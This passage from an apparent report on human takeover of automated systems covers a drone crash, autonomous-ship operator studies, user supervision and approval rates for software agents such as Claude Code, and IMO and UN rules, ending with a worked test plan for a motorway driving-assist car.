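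A vivid picture can also mislead. Lynch analysed the crash of a Watchkeeper military surveillance drone at West Wales Airport. Five people were in the ground control station, including two pilots supervising an automatic landing in a gusty crosswind.

The drone drifted off the runway, and the automation did not detect contact with the ground in the time allowed. It therefore abandoned the landing and began to climb for another attempt, as its designers intended. An alert appeared on one display, but the crew were watching the video from the drone, which showed grass that seemed to be stationary. Air traffic control had also told them that the drone had touched down. The first pilot believed it had landed on the grass and cut the engine six seconds after the automation abandoned the landing. The drone, then about 40 feet up, glided across a road into a tree.

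The crew acted quickly on a mistaken understanding, much as the pilot of Air France 447 did. If they had done nothing, the drone would probably have survived. Lynch suggests making such alerts more noticeable and training operators in how to use video. She warns that video could also distract operators in control rooms for ships. A designer might also put the drone's height on the video, where the crew were already looking.

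Her account of the crew's beliefs comes from the official accident report, which she and her colleagues interpreted with four experts on unmanned systems. The sequence of events is fairly well established, but what each pilot was thinking is partly inferred.

### Warnings that operators did not pursue

In *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) had eight operators from two Swedish government agencies think aloud while handling simulated emergencies on autonomous ships. Each three-hour session covered three to five of ten scenarios.

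Several operators did not investigate a clear warning about another vessel. They reasoned that ships meet all the time, so an autonomous ship must be able to handle an encounter. Their experience made the event look routine even though the ship's software had signalled uncertainty. A louder alarm might not have helped, because these operators had noticed the warning and judged it unimportant.

Experienced operators may also make the opposite mistake and take control while the danger is still slight, because they spot risks that the software misses. One operator considered a group of kayaks that might turn back into the ship's path. Asplund and Ulfvengren suggest letting the operator tell the ship about the hesitating kayak and leaving the ship to respond. This fits Woods and Sarter's advice on redirecting automation, but it works only if the ship can use the hint and there is time to give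 it.

The operators also wanted displays to show less as an accident came closer. When a collision is imminent, the display should show the two vessels and any other hazard in their paths, and leave past movements and signals for less urgent times. One operator pointed out that with personal settings, a colleague who takes over in a hurry may find an unfamiliar display with the water depths hidden. A simple remedy would be a standard emergency view that overrides personal settings.

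Asplund and Ulfvengren also argue that traditional human-centred design is unfit for these emergencies. A ship that can't bring itself to a safe state has met something its engineers didn't foresee, so they can't have designed the operator's controls for it. They recommend redesigning the engineers' work, with closer links between those who build the ships and those who operate them. This seems right for unforeseen events, and closer links would help with foreseeable ones too. But many takeovers follow faults that engineers can easily foresee, such as a failed sensor or a lost data link, and a team can test those with users in the ordinary way.

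### How many ships, and what a lost link does

Neither Veitch and colleagues nor Asplund and Ulfvengren measured how many ships one operator can supervise or how long that operator needs to understand a ship that suddenly requires help, both of which a shipping company would want to know. In 2021 Veitch and colleagues noted a shortage of data on errors between ship and shore, and hoped their simulator would supply some.

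Such experiments need to test what happens when several ships need help at once, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each ship needs 15 minutes of help every ten hours, or 2.5% of the time. When one of an operator's three ships calls for help, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs it is about 5%. With ten ships, the chance is about 20%. These figures assume that the calls are unrelated, but a storm could make several ships call at once, as the power cut did with Waymo's taxis. An experiment that spaces out its failures would therefore overestimate the number of ships one person can handle.

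The time an operator needs to understand the problem matters as much. On Johnsen and Park's rough estimate of 2 to 10 minutes, a ship at 10 knots would travel about 600 metres to 3 kilometres before the operator had dealt with the problem. That may be acceptable on the open ocean but not for a ferry on a city canal.

The estimate may be optimistic for someone who has been doing another job. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, point out that an operator called in at short notice may first have to work out where on the ship the problem is and what help is needed. On a warship with a small crew, the task may also be that person's secondary duty. They conclude that designers should avoid such arrangements where possible, though they base this on reasoning rather than an experiment.

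A degraded data link makes all of this worse. The picture may lose detail, arrive late or freeze. A frozen picture of a calm sea looks much like a live one, so the failure can be silent unless the display shows the age of each image. If the freeze goes unnoticed for a minute at 10 knots, the ship is about 300 metres from where it appears to be. An operator who sees the ship's turn too late because of a delay will also tend to overcorrect, like Bainbridge's novice.

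If the link fails completely, the operator loses the warning and the means to respond at the same time, so the ship needs a fallback that works without anyone's approval, such as slowing down or holding its position. The operator needs to know in advance what the ship will do. Stopping is not always safe, because a stopped ship can drift towards rocks or block a channel.

### Plans, pauses and progress displays

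People who supervise software agents often have more time and less at stake than people who supervise remote ships. A typical agent reads web pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms or writes and runs code. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports tests of an agent that Microsoft researchers built with controls intended to keep the user involved. The user can edit the plan before the agent starts, pause the agent, take over its browser and hand control back. The agent also asks for approval before actions that its developers have labelled irreversible, such as uploading a file. For borderline actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

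The researchers first tested the agent with a simulated user, a second language model that could give advice. The agent alone completed 30.3% of 162 difficult tasks. It completed 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for each task, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

This improvement is large, but it is weak evidence about supervision. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none, which could account for most of the 21.6-percentage-point gain if those answers were usually right. It had information that a real user might lack. More importantly, it responded when the agent asked, whereas a human supervisor also has to notice mistakes that the agent doesn't report.

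Twelve people then used the agent for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They gave it a good usability score (74.6 out of 100), and many valued being able to edit the plan, usually to add a preference. Some found it hard to return to a task that had been running in the background, and one said that watching the agent throughout "defeats the whole purpose".

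*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the same three tasks with 12 users, employees of a technology company who already knew about agents. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, user and agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium prices in 10 of 12, or 16 of 31 overall. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the browser showed only two.

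The log contained plenty of information, but people found it long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of summary with another 12 participants. Participants found the fewest errors when they used a flowchart of the agent's process. A list comparing the task's requirements with what the agent had done worked best. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a tidy outline of the process probably encouraged that impression.

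The researchers built the lessons into a new display and tested it with 12 more people. Compared with the original display:

- they found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations
- their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations better)
- when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be a moderate improvement or a slight decline. The rise in confidence is worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to check again. The project is a fair example of human-centred design, yet its display saved time without clearly helping users catch mistakes.

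### Approving and interrupting

Usage records cover far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default at the time, users had to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops, and usually lasts less than a minute.)

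Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something needs correcting. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred.

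The interruption rate doesn't show whether supervision improved, because the records don't include how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose new users face a serious problem in 6 turns out of 100 and stop 5 of them, while experienced users, who attempt harder work, face one in 30 and stop 9. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often but miss 21 problems instead of one.

In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the program. A takeover is therefore often an ordinary part of the work rather than a response to failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches.

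Approval is a weaker check than it appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

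With that many testers, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%, so chance does not explain the result. The setting may explain it, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect from vigilance research.

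Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of requests to approve single actions. This suggests that people think more carefully about a plan than about a stream of small requests, which is an argument for shared plans. The difference could also arise because plans need changing more often, or because rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a revision.

### Stopping halfway

Pausing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each original after copying it, and the user pauses it after 400. Neither database is now complete. To take over, the user has to find out exactly where the agent stopped and whether the last copy succeeded before the agent deleted the original, then decide whether it is safer to finish the job or reverse it.

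Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) treat this as part of the design problem in their research agenda, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. A system that transfers control must allow for people's delays in responding and for actions already under way. They recommend that agents keep a record of outstanding commitments as well as their current step. For the database, the agent would note which records exist where and what remains to be deleted.

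Irreversible actions shorten the time budget. Once an agent has emailed a customer, the user cannot stop the email, even if they notice the mistake a second later. A request for approval lengthens the budget by making the agent wait, but the wait helps only if the user reads the request. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests become a burden, and that referring a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise achieves little. It is probably better to ask rarely and show the consequence ("this will delete 600 records that have no copy") than to ask about every command.

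Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its records were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would take 1.6 irreversible ones on average, although these are probably concentrated in certain jobs. The estimate comes from judging each action separately, but a half-finished move may be very hard to reverse even when each of its steps is reversible. Anthropic could not reconstruct such sequences from these records.

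Four participants in the *Magentic-UI* study asked to return to an earlier step, change it and run the task again from there. This would make takeovers much easier when the agent is searching or drafting. If the agent has already sent an email or made a payment, it would also need to tell the user which effects it can't reverse.

### What people say and what records leave out

Asplund and Ulfvengren gave up realism to learn how operators reason. Interviewers asked questions during the emergency scenarios and supplied missing information aloud. Their questions revealed why an operator dismissed a warning, but these interruptions made the operators' response times meaningless. The researchers therefore didn't treat success or failure in the scenarios as a finding.

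Usage records avoid the artificial setting of a study but don't show why users interrupted an agent. Anthropic had its own model classify the interruptions, and the researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons. Checks on internal data showed that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Researchers also can't tell from a record whether a user who didn't intervene had watched the agent closely and found nothing wrong, or had been away.

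The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. The rise in automatic approval may therefore partly reflect who stayed, as well as changes in individual behaviour. In a later Anthropic study, users averaged 20 hours a week, which gives them far more practice as supervisors than a driver who gets a takeover request twice a year.

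Anthropic's experiment with a planted command also suggests a way to measure performance. Researchers could have seafarers supervise either one ship or six in a simulated control room for several quiet hours, then freeze one ship's video without warning. They would record how long each person took to notice, whether they could correctly say where the ship was, and what they did next. For software agents, researchers could plant an error halfway through a long task and count how many users left the files in a usable state.

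## Expert consensus: what standards and regulators require

A requirement in a standard or regulation records what experts judged sensible and agreed on, but it doesn't prove that a compliant system will work. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation's advocacy director makes a similar point, calling the new rules for driverless cars a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology. Experts also wrote the aviation rules that let Boeing assume how pilots would respond to a trim fault.

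Expert agreement is still some evidence that a requirement is sound, because the drafters include people who have seen systems fail, and manufacturers and governments have had a chance to object. That evidence is weaker when the experts have borrowed from one another. The new international code for autonomous ships defines human-centred design in almost the same words as ISO 9241-210, so their agreement on this point is closer to one opinion than two independent ones.

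### Ships: four states with written limits

The closest match to Earthy and Downs's four states is in the rules for ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) relies on an "operational envelope", a written description of what the ship can do and under what conditions. The code defines four conditions in relation to it:

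- In **normal operation**, the ship is inside its envelope.
- In a **degraded state**, one system is outside the conditions it was designed for, but the ship as a whole can stay inside its envelope.
- In a **fallback state**, the ship can't stay inside its envelope and has entered a condition that its designers planned in advance.
- In an **unsafe state**, the ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

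If fog obscures the view of a ship's cameras but its radar still works well enough for the voyage, the ship is in a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship might slow down and hold its position, which would be its fallback state. If the engine also fails and the ship starts to drift, it is in an unsafe state, and people ashore use a contingency plan.

These definitions make the border between states clearer than it is for most cars on the road, because the owner has to write down the limits. Each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within those limits, which is reasonable to require but hard to achieve. The US investigation of Tesla is largely about whether software detected that its cameras' view had deteriorated.

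The code uses "fallback state" inconsistently. One clause on fault tolerance applies the term to a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which would normally be a degraded state under the code's definitions. This may be a drafting error, but a designer who followed the clause might keep a ship going when, under the definitions, it should stop.

### Taking over a ship

IMO's main provisions on takeover are that:

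- crew and remote operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and take control
- the override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides
- alerts should cover a critical system that is about to exceed its limits, as well as one that already has
- one situation should produce only one alert, if practicable
- remote operators should take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before it receives its certificates.

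Most of these requirements agree with the evidence. Woods and Sarter recommended warning people before a system reaches a limit, and the 737 MAX crews had to sort through several alerts that had one cause. But an immediate override doesn't give anybody ample time. The crew of a Watchkeeper drone could cut the engine at once, and did so because of a mistaken belief. A design team has to make control available immediately and have the system warn people early that they may need to take it.

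Another provision looks unachievable. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No experiment described so far shows that people can do this, and several show that they can't. The clause is better read as an aim than as something an inspector could verify.

The reversionary state gets a brief mention. If the navigation system fails, people should be able to operate the ship safely "by alternative means". An officer aboard could steer by hand, but an uncrewed ship would probably need a second system, since remote control may depend on the equipment that has failed. Remote operators also need qualifications at least as high as the international convention requires of seafarers, although qualified operators can still lose skills they don't practise.

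The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), governments plan to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

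The drafting history also shows how unsettled the provisions on people are. Germany and co-sponsors' *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) offered new text for a chapter on people. The adopted code has no such chapter, and its provisions on people are spread over several others. The committee postponed Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction until an "experience-building phase", in which governments will report how the code works in practice.

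Putting it off is defensible because the experience may provide evidence that the drafters lacked, but that depends on what governments report. The committee planned to start designing the reporting form in December 2026. If the form covers only accidents, it will miss nearly everything of interest here. It should also record how often operators took over, how much time they had, and whether they understood the problem correctly.

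### Cars: a safety case instead of a test

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations voted on 24 June 2026 for the first global rules on fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both describe the rules as adopted. That is slightly premature for the regulation under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, which the United Nations (2026) still calls a draft in its formal notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object by the end of January 2027, six months after the notice.

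The manufacturer must make a safety case, a documented argument that the automated driving is acceptably safe. According to the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

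This approach suits a technology that meets countless combinations of events, because a manufacturer can prepare for a fixed test without making the car much safer. But the manufacturer decides much of what gets examined and may leave out something important, as Boeing did. Monitoring can reveal the omission later if the company learns about its crashes, but Ford often did not learn about them.

UN Regulation 157, the older rule for cars that keep their lane without constant supervision, is more prescriptive about takeover. The car must request a takeover, give the driver a minimum time to respond, and perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop, if the driver does not. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among dozens of regulations that the forum might amend at its June session.

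GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment to the new regulation that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording seems more accurate, because a car that stops in a fast lane may not have minimised the risk. The same amendment corrects a clause about where a person is looking, which suggests that the regulation also covers cars whose users may have to drive.

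The matching amendment to a parallel global regulation, also listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in the same table. At 120 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 139 metres to stop. If its sensors detect a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead, it must start braking within 61 metres, or about 1.8 seconds. The driver's time budget in the motorway example was 3.6 seconds, based on much firmer braking. A car that waits all 3.6 seconds for the driver can no longer stop in time at the gentler rate, so it should start slowing down while it prompts the driver to take over.

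### Defence, nuclear power and AI in general

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets the firmest requirements of these texts for the design method. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it says that projects must apply a recognised human-centred approach throughout a system's life. The compulsory activities are much the same as those in ISO 9241-210, but users must also take part in testing after the AI has been retrained, when its behaviour may have changed even though the screen looks the same.

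Projects must also analyse how people and AI divide the work in every mode and at every level of autonomy. Training should include unusual cases that "trigger reversionary ways of working", the clearest reference to the reversionary state in any of these documents. This recommendation fits the evidence that people need to practise working without the automation and handling unexpected faults.

The ministry also states that a well-managed human-centred approach will help optimise performance and reduce risk. Like Earthy and Downs, it gives no evidence with this claim. The policy dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

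*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) is a technical specification for AI of any kind. It covers how to observe and change a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. The first edition was still current in July 2026. Including the cost of transfer is helpful because designers can easily forget that somebody has to stop what they are doing during a handover.

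NUREG-0711, the US nuclear regulator's guide to reviewing human factors programmes, covers degraded instrumentation, which O'Hara and colleagues found to be common in digital plants. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, by means that suit the risk and context, once the Act's duties for those systems apply.

### Precise about machines, vague about people

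Most of the numbers in these texts concern machines and records. For example, an autonomous ship should keep its data for at least 30 days, and the amendment that gives the braking figure also specifies images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. Requirements concerning people are usually given in words. IMO asks for "ample time" and for control "in a time frame that minimizes risk", and the Ministry of Defence asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". The exception is Regulation 157, which sets a minimum time for the driver.

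There are good reasons not to set a number. Ten minutes may be ample on the open ocean but useless on a canal. In the simulator experiments, the time drivers took also depended on the situation. Another reason is that manufacturers may treat a minimum as a target.

A requirement to give operators "ample" time to take control cannot be tested. A ship's owner could allow 90 seconds and call it ample, and an inspector who disagreed would have no criterion for rejecting it. If the owner had to state a time and show that nearly all operators can take control within it, the requirement could be tested, and the time could still vary from ship to ship.

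The texts also differ in how much they cover beyond the moment of takeover. IMO covers normal, degraded and fallback states and the return to normal operation in some detail, but has much less on working without the automation. The Ministry of Defence requires analysis of every mode, but leaves the project team to define them.

### Turning the texts into work on the motorway car

The motorway car's driver supervises throughout, so neither Regulation 157 nor the ship code applies to it. A design team can still borrow from them. Suppose the team is working on the moment when the lane markings fade and the car stops steering. The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) names five aspects of a change of state, which the team could fill in like this:

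- **Target:** the driver steers while the car holds its speed.
- **Criteria:** the camera has lost confidence in the markings for half a second.
- **Process:** a tone sounds, the wheel vibrates, and the car keeps steering until the driver does.
- **Effects:** the driver is steering and knows it.
- **Side effects:** a startled driver may touch the brake, which cancels the speed control as well.

The last item is an easily missed case in which one transition triggers another, so a driver who expected to lose half the assistance loses all of it.

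The team then needs a time budget. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it is travelling at 33.3 metres per second and pointing 1 degree off straight ahead when the steering stops, it moves sideways at 33.3 × sin 1°, or about 0.58 metres per second, and reaches the line in 1.4 seconds. If the driver takes two seconds to notice, which seemed a reasonable limit at the start, the car will already have crossed the line.

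The car has to warn the driver before the steering stops, because a warning at that moment comes too late, whatever it sounds like. If the camera can judge the markings 100 metres ahead, the car can warn 3 seconds earlier, giving the driver 4.4 seconds in total. A map of current roadworks could give much longer. This earlier warning is IMO's alert for a system that is about to exceed its limits, with the warning time specified.

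The table applies the same reasoning to each state and to three of the twelve transitions. The pass marks are illustrative, and a real team would set them according to the harm a failure could cause.

| State or transition | Who controls | What the driver must know | Time budget | Fallback | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Car steers and holds speed; driver supervises | Which hazards the car won't handle | None running, but one can start at any moment | Driver | After a month's use, drivers watch the road less than an agreed minimum |
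| **Degraded** | Driver steers; car holds speed | Steering is off, speed control is on | 1.4 s if the driver lets go | Car sounds an alarm and slows down | More than 1% of drivers let the car cross the line |
| **Emergency** (stopped vehicle 200 m ahead) | Driver or automatic braking | The vehicle isn't moving; whether the car is braking | 3.6 s | Automatic emergency braking | More than 1% would have crashed without automatic braking |
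| **Reversionary** | Driver | Nothing is steering or holding speed | Depends on traffic | Driver stops somewhere safe | After six months with the assistance, drivers are measurably worse by hand |
| **Normal to degraded** (markings fade) | Car steers until the driver does | Steering is about to stop | 4.4 s with early warning, 1.4 s without | Car holds its last path and slows down | More than 1% cross the line |
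| **Normal to reversionary** (planned exit) | Car until the driver takes over | The car won't take the exit by itself | 30 s, if the request comes 1 km before | Car stays in lane and misses the exit | More than 1% swerve for the exit, or think the car is still steering |
| **Reversionary to normal** (switching on) | Driver until the car confirms each function | Which functions have engaged | None, if the driver keeps steering | Driver carries on by hand | More than 1% let go before the steering engages |

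The 30 seconds allowed for the exit is slightly more than the slowest driver took in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried takeovers. Missing an exit delays the driver by only ten minutes, so the car can give the driver plenty of time and has no need to stop.

A team under pressure would probably drop the two tests that take a month or more. Those two address the weakness in Ford's tests, which checked what people understood after only one drive.

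### Too many transitions to test

An obvious objection is that this much testing is impractical. Testing all twelve transitions with and without a warning, by day and by night, and on dry and wet roads gives 96 conditions (12 × 2 × 2 × 2), without counting fog, drowsiness or motorcyclists. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drivers fail in a given condition, the team must test about 299 drivers with no failures. Each driver can be surprised only once, so every condition needs new drivers, and the programme would require nearly 29,000 people.

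The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its policy that nobody is likely to identify every input that an AI system might receive outside its intended design. The covering note describes the policy as in many ways an "ideal end state". Where a project can't yet comply, its team should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

The answer is to choose tests according to risk. The ministry wants the level of confidence in a system's performance to match the risk of failure. Teams must deal with the failures they can reasonably expect and tell the risk owner about any they can't design out. IMO similarly wants the detail of an application and the number of independent safeguards to be in proportion to the risk.

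For the motorway car, the team might pick the eight most dangerous conditions and test each with 299 drivers, then test the other 88 with ten drivers each. That takes about 3,300 people, or 11% of the full programme. It is still expensive, but a company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars could afford it. The ten-driver tests would catch only gross errors, because a condition that all ten drivers pass could still have a true failure rate of 26%.

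Selecting test conditions by risk is right in principle, but to rank the conditions the team must guess how drivers will respond, which is what the tests are supposed to find out. A team that shared Boeing's assumption about trim faults would have ranked those faults low. A sensible precaution is to fully test a few low-ranked conditions chosen at random. If drivers do badly in any of them, the ranking is unreliable and the team should redo it.

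The team can also reduce the number of transitions by having the car give up steering and speed control together. In this example, that would remove the degraded state and leave three states with only six transitions between them. Drivers could also no longer assume that the car is steering because it is holding its speed. But they would lose all assistance whenever the markings faded, which is the all-or-nothing arrangement that Woods and Sarter warned against. The simpler design might well be better when a roadworks map gives a long warning, but it would probably be worse with a 3-second warning, because the driver would have to take over both speed and steering in that time.
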